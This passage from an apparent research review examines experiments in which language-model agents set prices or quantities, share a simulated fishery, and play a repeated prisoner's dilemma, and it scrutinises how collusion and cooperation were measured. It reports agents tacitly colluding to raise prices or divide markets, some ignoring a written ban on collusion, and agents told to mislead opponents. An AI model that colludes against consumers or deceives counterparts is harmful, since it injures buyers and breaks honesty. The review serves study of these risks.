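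Lin and colleagues looked for market division, in which each firm leaves one product to the other. One measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their mean. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. A firm that makes 80 units of A and 5 of B has a mean of 42.5 and a standard deviation of 37.5, so its coefficient is 0.88. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report in *Institutional AI* that in the original experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, the coefficient approached 1, and the low-cost firm effectively monopolised its cheaper product in all ten runs reported for these costs.

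However, firms can specialise without raising prices. Competing firms would also specialise somewhat, because their costs differ. Solving for the competitive equilibrium gives 46.7 units of each firm's cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, for a coefficient of 0.27 and a price of $63.33. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the agents often settled at roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did this, each favouring its cheaper product, the price would be $57.50. The market would look almost completely divided, but buyers would pay less than under competition and the firms would earn slightly less.

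In a later revision with six newer models, Lin and colleagues also measured harm to consumers. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The researchers divided it by its competitive level, so a ratio below 1 means buyers are worse off than under competition. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each product had a single seller and the ratio was about 0.73. A full cartel would have produced 0.67, so this run does look like collusion. Many models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

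Market division is also easier to sustain than a cartel in one product. A firm with a monopoly on the product it makes more cheaply earns 1,800 per round. It could earn an extra 200 for one round by entering the other market, but a return to competition would then reduce its profit to 1,444 per round. The division therefore holds when the discount factor δ is at least 200/556, or 0.36. Because each firm has a cost advantage in one product, the split is obvious and the firms don't need to discuss it. In the representative run, neither agent re-entered a market it had left, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents expected retaliation.

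A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt. Agents were told that making very little of a product, or none, might be justified if this raised profit, especially when costs were high. An agent that followed this advice might abandon its costlier product without thinking about retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent justified leaving a market by saying that the price there was below its cost. The best evidence against this explanation is a run in which the two costs were 49 and 50. Competing firms would have made nearly equal amounts of both products, but the agents still divided the market.

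### Later silent Cournot experiments

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They gave every run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels. Over 90 runs with no rule against collusion, the average tier was 3.10, and half the runs were in the most severe tier. Mixed pairs scored about as high as identical ones, so sharing a model cannot fully explain the high scores. But the tiers do not account for price, so a heavily specialised market could be rated severely collusive even if its buyers were paying less than the competitive price.

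The researchers then tried two ways of preventing collusion, with 90 runs of each. A written ban in the prompt had almost no effect. The average tier was 3.02, and 44% of runs were still in the top tier. In the other condition, a program monitored output and market shares, issued warnings, fined firms between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend them from the market. The average tier fell to 1.82, and only 5.6% of runs were in the top tier. Text without consequences did little to change these agents' output, though it came from the experimenters, not from a rival.

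Silent agents can also raise prices when there is only one product to sell. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 agents choose their output and how much to invest in cutting costs. In nine duopoly runs of 300 rounds, the average price over the last 50 rounds was between 10% and just over 80% above the Cournot–Nash level. In three runs with five firms of different sizes, it was 12% to 32% above. The four largest firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than its competitive amount and so benefited from the high price without helping to maintain it.

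High prices could mean that the agents were bad at finding the most profitable output. To check this, Deshpande and Jacobson paired GPT-4 with a program that always chose its best response to the previous round's output. In all three runs, GPT-4 settled at the competitive output and price. This makes incompetence a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because a program that moves steadily towards equilibrium is easier to learn from than another language model that is still experimenting.

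### Quantity-setting agents that can talk

No published experiment appears to have compared standard Cournot markets of language-model agents with and without messages. The nearest is a trading duopoly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), where agents choose the size of their orders instead of their output. In the talk condition, each agent could attach a message of up to 30 words to its order, and the other agent read it in the next period. The prompt stated that messages did not affect prices or profits. The researchers ran 40 sessions of 200 periods for each of three set-ups, two with Qwen3-8B and one with Mistral-7B.

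A judge model labelled a random sample of 300 messages from each set-up. Across all set-ups, 71% proposed or referred to the two traders acting together, but 44% proposed trading more and only 25% proposed trading less. If a cartel of traders would keep its orders small, as a Cournot cartel restricts output, many of these joint plans proposed the opposite of what a cartel would do.

Even the proposals to trade less were mostly innocent. A typical one read "V is zero. Let's stay neutral", where V determines how profitable it is to trade. When V is near zero, trading little is the best choice with or without a cartel, so the researchers also calculated the rates without messages that gave V as zero. A judge that counted every reference to joint action as collusion would have found a lot of it here, but its count would not have shown whether the traders had restricted their orders.

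### Conversation that raised prices

In price-setting or Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and buyers decide how much to buy from each. The two experiments that switch conversation on and off build on a design by Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*. Two firms sell similar products at a cost of $2 per unit, and each sells

1,400 − 200 × (its own price) + 100 × (its rival's price).

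If both firms compete, each charges $6 and earns $3,200 per round. In a cartel, each charges $8 and earns $3,600. A firm that cheats on the cartel does best by charging $6.50, which earns it $4,050 for one round. The discount factor needed to sustain the cartel is (4,050 − 3,600) / (4,050 − 3,200), which is again 9/17.

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of GPT-4 and the same competitive and cartel prices. In the version with conversation, the firms took turns discussing any topic before setting their prices, speaking three times each round. The prompts did not suggest cooperating. Without conversation, prices began to rise after about 200 rounds and had settled around $7 by round 400, for a collusion index of 0.5. With conversation, the firms agreed on prices within the first 30 rounds and eventually charged close to $8, for an index of nearly 1.

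The messages changed along with the prices. In round 20, one firm suggested trying different price points while keeping a reasonable difference between them, and the other agreed. Later agreements named a specific price instead of a range, and the firms' prices fluctuated less, as one would expect if messages helped the firms choose among possible cartels.

Wu and colleagues also took the first 400 rounds of the open run, including its dialogue, and continued for 200 more without conversation. Prices settled between $7 and $8, much as in the silent condition. If the agents had permanently adopted a more collusive rule, prices should have stayed at $8. The decline suggests that the agents needed new messages to keep prices up, although closing the channel also changed their prompts.

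Wu and colleagues ran each setting only five times, and the prices above come from the one run per setting that they present in the main text. They also stopped a run once the two prices had stayed close together, between the competitive and cartel levels, for 200 rounds. Silent firms that paused at $7 therefore could not raise their prices further, so the stopping rule may have exaggerated the long-run difference.

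### Conversation that lowered prices

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) used the same market with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Portuguese, and with the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in Portuguese. In every run with conversation, they also encouraged the agents to "actively explore" prices in search of more profit, so the fair comparison is with silent agents that received the same encouragement. The table gives each firm's median price and the two firms' combined average profit per round.

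| | Prices in silence | Prices with conversation | Combined profit in silence | Combined profit with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | $7.30 and $7.30 | $6.79 and $6.82 | $6,743 | $6,170 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | $8.30 and $8.30 | $4.95 and $5.44 | $7,115 | $5,458 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.01 and $8.90 | $7.02 and $7.21 | $6,621 | $6,198 |

Combined profit was lower with conversation in all three comparisons, and was below the $6,400 the firms would have earned by competing. Five of the six median prices fell and the other rose by one cent, although three of those that fell had been above the cartel price of $8 without conversation. The two Sabiá-3 firms earned almost the same with conversation, whereas one had earned twice as much as the other without it.

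The apparent effect of conversation depends heavily on the choice of silent baseline. Silent English-language Gemini agents that were not encouraged to explore had median prices of $6.80 and $6.20. Compared with these, conversation would appear to have raised prices slightly, but the encouragement to explore could account for the rise.

Conversation may appear to lower prices partly because it delays their rise. Neves and Bussmann report that agents that could talk took about 150 rounds to settle above the competitive price, and the low early prices pull down the average for the whole run. Delay is a poor explanation for the Portuguese Gemini run, though, where each firm's median price was below $6.

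The English-language Gemini agents' messages sound much more collusive than their prices look. In round 17, one firm asked whether the other had considered price collusion. They then agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents in the next round, though either could deviate from this range by up to 15 cents if it saw a good opportunity and explained itself afterwards. In later rounds, both firms repeatedly said that they were not proposing explicit collusion, and one warned that sharing prices "could be interpreted as collusion". A judge model could reasonably have marked these messages as attempts to coordinate, but the median price was about 50 cents lower than without messages.

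The agreement also included no threat of retaliation if one firm undercut the other, and its exception for good opportunities gave each firm an excuse to leave. Neves and Bussmann attribute the slow rise in prices to the agents' caution about price wars and collusion. That is plausible, but they selected representative runs without saying how many they had conducted, so the differences could be due to chance. They also write that the Portuguese Gemini agents outperformed the English ones when the agents could talk, which contradicts their table.

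This result suggests that agents can discuss collusion at length without achieving it, but it is weak evidence that conversation lowers prices in general. Wu and colleagues' GPT-4 agents agreed on specific prices, while the Gemini agents agreed on small steps and kept disowning the plan. This difference in wording may explain the difference in prices, but the two experiments also used different models and instructions. Testing the explanation would require repeated runs of both models under the same instructions.

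Agrawal and colleagues liken their double-auction result to that of Wu and colleagues, because seller messages were associated with higher prices in both. But the auction sellers earned less on average with messages, whereas a price increase from $7 to $8 in Wu and colleagues' price-setting market would raise each firm's profit from $3,500 to $3,600. Agents have also fixed prices in other experiments, but those always allow messages, so prices with and without them can't be compared.

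### High prices without conversation

Firms in these markets often reach high prices without communicating. In the price-setting experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, GPT-4 agents played 21 duopoly runs of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the results and repeats the experiment with another model.

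A small difference in wording between two prompts had a large effect on the prices set by agents that exchanged no messages. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but one also warned against undermining profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival could increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the one with the warning led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level.

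Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason. When a rival cut its price, the agents lowered their own and kept them lower for a while, as they would if they were punishing each other. They also wrote in their plans that they were concerned about price wars. To test whether these plans affected behaviour, the researchers rewound completed runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. It chose a higher price. This shows that text in an agent's prompt can cause higher prices. But the agent read the text as its own earlier thinking, and it might trust a rival's message less.

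Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the prompts but lower prices overall. With the prompt about protecting profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the prompt about undercutting. About 5% of runs with the profitability prompt ended above the monopoly price. Silent collusion therefore depends on the model and the prompt, so a study of messages needs its own silent condition rather than one taken from another study.

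Keppo and colleagues used a similar market to test how easily silent collusion breaks down. They ran each condition ten times, using agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to consider future profits charged an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. The premium fell to 10% when one agent considered only immediate profit, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. A message could supply those prices, but the agent would have no way to check them.

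High prices do not always mean that agents are colluding well. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, which was 57% above the competitive price but also well above the $1.92 that would have maximised their joint profit. When Keppo and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, the average fell to $1.04, just above the unit cost of $1. The written ban in the Cournot experiment did not have this effect, and GPT-5-mini's average collusion tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. An instruction that works in one market may fail in another, or the Cournot agents may not have regarded specialisation as collusion.

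### How the number of sellers changes the value of talk

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of silent sellers. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured every premium from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls and the cartel price rises as sellers join.

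| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Cartel price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.73 |
| Three | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.42 |
| Five | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.26 |

Because the five sellers' prices never converged, their price here is the lowest one charged in the final round, averaged over the runs. By this measure, they charged about 15% more than the competitive price, not 3%. Collusion still weakened with more than three sellers, as Keppo and colleagues concluded, but did not disappear.

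Experiments with people suggest that the gain from talking also depends on group size. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Fonseca and Normann compared price-setting markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without communication. Talk raised profits at every size, but medium-sized groups gained the most. Two people often collude without talking, so talk adds less, while large groups struggle to keep prices high even when they can talk. In *Communication in Cournot Competition* (2014), Waichman, Requate and Siang found that talk could also make quantity-setting markets more collusive.

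Fonseca and Normann's human groups kept colluding after they could no longer communicate. The GPT-4 agents of Wu and colleagues kept only part of their price increase when conversation ended. People may have learned from talking that they could trust each other, while the agents seem to have relied more on continued reassurance. One run is not enough to establish a general difference.

What people say to each other also affects how well they collude. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had people play a two-stage game in which they could sustain cooperation only if they expected cheating to be punished. Promises to collude helped, but credible threats to punish cheating helped most. This fits the Cournot calculation, where the cartel depends on what firms expect to happen after someone cheats. The Gemini agents' agreement covered the size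 of price rises and the excuses for departing from them, but not punishment.

The conversation experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Neves and Bussmann both used two sellers. In the silent runs that make the fairest comparison, prices were already about halfway or more from the competitive level to the cartel level, which left limited room for conversation to raise them further. A market with four or five sellers would better test the effect of conversation, since prices in the silent markets of that size studied by Keppo and colleagues were less than halfway to the cartel level.

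## A shared fishery with and without group discussion

In a shared fishery, unlike in a cartel, restraint benefits everyone who depends on the resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of language-model agents in this situation, the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim). Without group discussion, agents took more than a sustainable share more often and divided the catch less equally, but it was not clear that the resource collapsed sooner or that the agents earned less.

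### How the fishery works

Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the simulation removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, ton by ton.
2. A mayor announces what each agent caught.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in a group chat.
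4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The game lasts 12 months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. The instructions give each agent the goal of optimising its own income in the long run. They mention "many months" but no final month, so the agents can't reason backwards from a known last round.

The agents can sustainably catch 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons each, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each agent catches 15 tons instead, they take 75 together, the remaining 25 grow only to 50, and the sustainable catch falls to 5 tons each. At that point, catching 10 tons each would empty the lake, but a month without fishing would restore it to 100 tons.

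Each agent has an incentive to overfish because all five share the resulting loss. Once the total catch exceeds 50 tons, each extra ton caught means two fewer tons next month. The agent that catches the extra ton keeps all of it, but loses only 0.4 tons next month if the five agents split the fish equally.

GovSim has two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In the pasture scenario, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and in the pollution scenario, factory owners share a river. In all three, survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, and total gain is the amount each agent harvests over the game. An agent that harvests ten tons a month for 12 months has a total gain of 120. A gain of 20 with a survival time of one month means the agents took everything in the first month.

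### Removing the discussion

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models with discussion, then removed the discussion phase for four of the more successful ones: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Alibaba's Qwen-110B. They normally ran each model five times in each scenario. Over-usage in the table is the percentage of individual harvests that exceeded the sustainable level.

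| Scenario and model | Months survived with discussion | Months survived without | Over-usage with discussion | Over-usage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery, Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 28.5% | 25.7% |
| Fishery, Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 18.8% | 38.9% |
| Fishery, GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| Fishery, GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.4% | 31.7% |
| Pasture, Qwen-110B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 56.6% | 25.3% |
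| Pasture, Claude 3 Opus | 10.2 | 2.3 | 9.9% | 79.2% |
| Pasture, GPT-4-turbo | 2.0 | 2.8 | 35.1% | 73.7% |
| Pasture, GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.0 | 24.6% | 57.7% |
| Pollution, Qwen-110B | 3.6 | 3.0 | 55.8% | 53.7% |
| Pollution, Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | 3.8 | 34.5% | 51.1% |
| Pollution, GPT-4-turbo | 5.8 | 2.8 | 11.4% | 38.0% |
| Pollution, GPT-4o | 9.2 | 2.4 | 7.6% | 54.0% |

Over-usage was higher without discussion in nine of the 12 comparisons. The three exceptions all involve Qwen-110B.

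The paper gives the reduction in over-usage from communication as 21% in one place and 22% in another, both meaning percentage points. Averaged over the 12 rows, over-usage was 23.6% with discussion and 45.0% without, a gap of 21 points. The figure of 22 probably comes from averaging over individual runs. Claude's average survival times without discussion, such as 2.33 months, are possible with six runs but not with five, and weighting its scores without discussion as six runs widens the gap to 21.9 points. Over-usage was about half as high with discussion as without.

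Cutting the discussion phase can remove the mayor's report and the agents' notes as well as their messages. In the ordinary game, the report opens the group chat, and after the chat each agent writes down anything it should remember for its planning. The game's rules also describe the chat as a chance to negotiate and influence what others do next month. A cleaner comparison would keep the report and the note-taking in both conditions, so that only the messages differed.

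### What over-usage counts

Over-usage is the percentage of harvests above a threshold, so it does not measure how far the agents exceed the sustainable level. The threshold in practice must be the agent's equal share of the sustainable total, which is 10 tons in a full lake. If four agents catch 9 tons each and one catches 12, the total is 48 and they can continue indefinitely. If four catch 10 tons each and one catches 60, they empty the lake at once. Both cases score 20% because one harvest in five is above the threshold.

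This explains how Llama-3-8B could score 20.0% across the three scenarios although its agents always exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4 scored worse, at 27.1%, but lasted 3.9 months. Conversely, when GPT-4o's agents fished without discussion, nearly a third of their harvests were above the threshold, yet every run lasted the full 12 months.

Piatti and colleagues also seem to have counted harvests differently in the two conditions. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o completed every fishery run, so each score should represent a whole number of harvests out of 300 (five agents, 12 months and five runs). The scores without discussion do, as 11.33% is 34 harvests and 31.67% is 95. The scores with discussion, 0.51% and 0.35%, don't, because one harvest would be 0.33% and two would be 0.67%.

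In the fishery with discussion, Claude 3 Haiku's agents emptied the lake in the first month, catching about 20 tons each. All five harvests exceeded 10 tons, so over-usage should have been 100%, but the reported score was 35.71%, or 5 out of 14. The total of 14 may have counted chat turns as well as harvests, which would lower the score whenever agents talked.

If a counting error made the scores with discussion too low by a factor of 1.9 on average, the 21-point gap disappears. But five of the nine increases, including GPT-4o's in the fishery and pollution scenarios, would remain even if we multiplied every score with discussion by 2.8, the factor that Haiku's score implies. So discussion probably made some agents keep to their share more often, but the 21-point average is not a reliable estimate of how much.

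### Survival, earnings and equality

Without discussion, the resource lasted 5.9 months on average, compared with 6.8 months with it, and each agent's total gain was about 4 lower. Piatti and colleagues report *p*-values of 0.109 for survival time and 0.398 for gain, so neither difference is statistically significant. In the table, survival was longer with discussion in five comparisons, longer without it in five, and equal in two. Both ties are fishery results where the agents lasted all 12 months in either condition, so discussion could not have extended survival.

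Some large differences don't show up in the average. In the pollution scenario, GPT-4o agents lasted 9.2 months with discussion but only 2.4 without it, and Claude 3 Opus shows a similar gap in the pasture scenario. These gaps are hard to dismiss as noise. But in the pollution scenario, Claude 3 Opus agents with discussion exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, while those without it lasted 3.8 months.

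Messages can't have caused that early collapse, because the agents make their first harvest before sending any. It could be chance, or agents who expect to negotiate later may hold back less at the start. Comparing first-month harvests between the conditions would isolate the effect of the instructions, as comparing first-round asks would in the double auction.

The outcomes differed most clearly in how equally the agents shared the harvest. An equality score based on the Gini coefficient was about 4% lower without discussion (*p* < 0.001), which suggests that discussion helped the agents settle on a common figure, such as 10 tons each. Without a common figure, some agents will tend to catch more than an equal share and others less. Over-usage can then rise even if the total catch, and therefore the state of the lake, hardly changes.

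Agreeing on a catch limit may not raise earnings, because the limit may be too cautious. In one fishery chat between GPT-4 agents, the group had just caught 49 tons and one agent proposed a limit of 40. A full lake would recover to 100 tons after a catch of either 40 or 50, so the lower limit provides a margin for error but gives up 10 tons a month. In the fishery with discussion, GPT-4o's agents lasted all 12 months but harvested only 71 tons each out of a possible 120.

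### What the agents discussed

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 sort each message into one of eight categories, then combined the categories into three groups. Negotiation, which covers persuasion, seeking consensus and expressing disagreement, made up 62% of messages on average across the four models and three scenarios. Most of the rest shared information, and only a few concerned excuses or punishment. One of the researchers labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 72% of them.

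Under these definitions, proposing a solution counts as information and seeking agreement on a plan counts as negotiation, so "Let's each catch 10 tons" could count as either. The 62% is measured from the text of the messages, so the silent condition has no equivalent figure. It shows that the agents used the chat to bargain, but not that bargaining reduced their harvests. In the fishery, Qwen-110B and Claude 3 Opus both spent 66% of their messages negotiating, yet only Claude's over-usage was lower with discussion.

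Excuses and punishment together never exceeded 3% of messages for any of these models in any scenario. Like the Gemini sellers in the price-setting market, the fishing agents thus said little about what would happen to someone who broke an agreement. They also had no good way to punish anyone, because retaliating by overfishing would hurt the whole group.

### Reproductions and newer models

These results describe models from early 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the no-discussion test with newer ones. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ordinary fishery with three runs per model, always allowing discussion, and found that the same models sustained the lake. However, Llama-3-70B's over-usage was 100%, compared with 39% in the original, which adds to the doubts about how the original scores were calculated.

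In the reproduction, discussion also came too late for some groups. Five agents running on GPT-4o-mini caught 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake before they could talk. Curvo and colleagues then placed one GPT-4o-mini agent among four running on DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. In the first month of one example, the GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons while the others caught 10. After a DeepSeek agent suggested a limit of 10 tons each, the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed to it on the condition that the others kept to it too. All three runs with this mixture lasted 12 months.

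The message seems to have changed the harvest, but there was no version without discussion to compare it with. The GPT-4o-mini agent had also learned from the mayor that everyone else caught 10 tons, so it might have copied them even without discussion.

The proposed limit was also too high. After the agents had caught 60 tons, the remaining 40 would grow to 80, and they could sustainably catch only 40 of those. If each agent caught 10 tons, the stock would fall to 60 the next month and 20 the month after, and they would empty the lake in month four. The DeepSeek groups avoided this because the stronger agents cut their catches further when necessary. In groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake lasted 3.7 months on average, about as long as expected if a group overfishes once and then keeps to 10 tons each. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows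 that agents can destroy the resource even when they sincerely keep to an agreement.

Other evidence suggests that it helps agents to know the sustainable catch. Piatti and colleagues tested a prompt that told agents the most each could harvest without shrinking the resource if everyone took the same amount. They called this universalization, after the moral practice of asking what would happen if everybody acted in a certain way. In the reproduction, the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's survival time from one month to 12 and its total gain from 20 to the maximum of 120. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in a second *Reproducibility Study*, attribute most of the improvement to the numerical guidance rather than the moral principle. A discussion might help for the same reason if one agent works out the sustainable catch and tells the rest.

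Silverio and colleagues also found that some newer small models could sustain the resource, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform without discussion. A model that can calculate the sustainable limit itself has less need for another agent to supply it, although it may still predict that others will exceed that limit.

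Silent agents can also do much better or worse depending on how they are prompted to reason. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the communication period from GovSim and compared several prompts. One had each agent predict what the others would do and choose the best response. Another had it work out a division of labour from the shared situation and its own public role. The total gain was 207 with the first prompt and 400 with the second. These totals are apparently for the whole group, which could earn 600 in the standard game. The difference of 193 is far larger than the roughly 20 tons per group that discussion added in the original test, but the two experiments used different models. Yuan and colleagues also report no matching condition with messages, so their results can't show whether discussion would have added anything to the second prompt.

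Most other recent GovSim experiments keep discussion on throughout. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies which agents are connected, using chain, star, tree and complete networks.

### Other shared resources with a silent condition

Talk had much larger effects on outcomes in some recent experiments outside GovSim. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents made claims on a limited supply. In the competitive games, pairs stayed within the supply in 69.5% of rounds with talk and 21.8% without. They reached the best possible joint result in 33.0% of rounds with talk and 7.5% without. The silent games paired each model only with itself, so if the games with talk also paired different models, the pairings could account for part of the difference.

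*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a similar result for groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a common effort. Cooperation averaged 59% without messages and 92% when agents could write messages that everyone read. Cooperation increased most among models that rarely cooperated without messages. For example, xAI's Grok rose from 4.5% to 95%.

Unlike these two tasks, GovSim has a renewable stock. Two agents dividing a fixed supply only need to agree on shares that add up to no more than the total. The fishing agents must also work out how much to leave behind and revise that amount as the stock changes, so an agreement that works one month may fail the next. This could be one reason discussion had a weaker effect on survival in GovSim, though the models and prompts also differed.

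Talk can even shorten survival if it uses up resources. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spend energy to operate and take jobs to earn more. Removing the discussion phase saved energy and improved survival, but agents chose the same jobs as one another much more often. Discussion in this setting is not cheap talk because it uses energy, so the result reflects both the benefit of coordinating and the energy spent on it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares eight communication regimes in a sustainability game with GPT-5 mini, but it can't separate the effect of communication from chance because it has only one run per combination of settings.

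### People who could talk but not punish

Experiments with people suggest that talk can protect a shared resource even when nobody can enforce an agreement. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could only talk, only fine each other, or do both. Talk alone raised joint earnings considerably, and repeated discussions helped more than a single one. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best. *Communication Among Harvesters Leads to Sustainable Fishing Behaviour* (Owusu, Kulesz and Merico, 2021) likewise concludes that talk makes fishing more sustainable.

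The ordinary GovSim game resembles the treatment with repeated talk and no fines, but discussion in GovSim had no clear effect on earnings. An effect on survival would have been especially hard to detect in the fishery, because the silent agents already lasted more than 10 months on average with every model. Similarly, in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), human groups harvesting apples preserved the resource about equally well with and without communication, because they already did well in silence. Language-model groups tended to exhaust the resource even in a shorter and more generous version of the game.

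*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closest to adding enforcement. The experiment used eight newer models in a modified GovSim fishery where each agent needed seven tons a month to remain in the game. All groups could talk, and some could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and have the simulation enforce them. The laws could cap catches, impose penalties or expel members.

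When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups with talk alone lasted 12 months without any member starving, compared with 75.0% of groups with talk and enforceable laws. The difference is significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made (*p* = 0.211). When the lake's capacity shrank until it could barely feed everyone, only 5% of groups in each condition succeeded. Enforcement depended on the agents' votes, and they approved only about a third of the catch limits they proposed.

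## Strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public good game

We can't tell from a change in prices or harvests whether agents adopted a new rule or applied their old one to new information. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied this by comparing each agent's play with a library of known strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, neutral agents looked more forgiving when they could send messages. In a public good game, messages mainly helped deceptive agents at the expense of the rest. Play changed in both games, but the agents may still have been following the same rules as before.

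### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Every agent ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The payoffs matched those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round after each one. That chance is high enough for a grim trigger strategy to sustain cooperation if nobody makes mistakes. In fact, every game lasted 30 rounds. If the stated chance had been real, only about one game in 31,000 would have lasted that long.

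The agents were told that unintended actions could happen, but not that the experimenters reversed each choice with probability 0.1. With these reversals, two players who always chose to cooperate would each average 2.89 per round instead of 3, and two who always chose to defect would each average 1.29 instead of 1.

Each agent had one of three personas. Neutral agents received no extra instruction. Benevolent agents were told to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive, but to defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and that they might consider misleading the opponent. Each of the six persona pairings played 15 games in each of the two conditions, for a total of 180 games.

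The personas did not always behave as their names suggest. In the paper's printed payoffs, apparently from the open condition, two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each per round, while two benevolent agents averaged only 1.90. Across all their opponents, benevolent agents meant to cooperate in 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them. Deception did not raise payoffs in this game. Against a neutral opponent, a deceptive agent averaged 1.69, while a neutral agent averaged 2.33.

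Tirapongprasert and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate a population in which personas that earn more than average become more common. They repeated the simulation 2,000 times with resampled games. A wholly deceptive population could resist small numbers of newcomers in 26% of the simulations without messages, but in none of those with messages. Messages also changed the most stable population from neutral to benevolent. This second change depends on a very small difference in payoffs, as a benevolent agent earned 2.34 against a neutral one, while neutral agents earned 2.33 against each other.

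### Matching play to known strategies

Tirapongprasert and colleagues took their known strategies from the Axelrod library, a collection of programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and scored each by how often it would have made the agent's intended move. For example, suppose that the opponent defects in round 2 and cooperates in every other round:

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
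|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's intended move** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Two-tits-for-tat** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Hard tit-for-tat** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Two-tits-for-tat defects if the opponent defected in either of the last two rounds. Hard tit-for-tat defects if the opponent defected in any of the last three. Here, two-tits-for-tat matches all four moves, and the other two strategies match three each.

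These strategies all cooperate until a player defects, so only rounds that follow a defection can distinguish them. The accidental reversals therefore help identify the strategies. Even if both players always meant to cooperate, at least one would appear to defect in 19% of rounds.

Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh strategies such as hard tit-for-tat and two-tits-for-tat. With messages, their best matches included forgiving tit-for-tat, which overlooks a defection if the opponent has defected in no more than a tenth of the rounds so far. The probability that a neutral agent returned to cooperating after both players had defected rose from 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) to 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27).

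Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication makes honest cooperators more forgiving, but the strategies that the agents most resembled support this only for neutral agents. With messages, benevolent agents most resembled hard tit-for-tat, one of the harsh strategies. Deceptive agents resembled constant defectors with or without messages.

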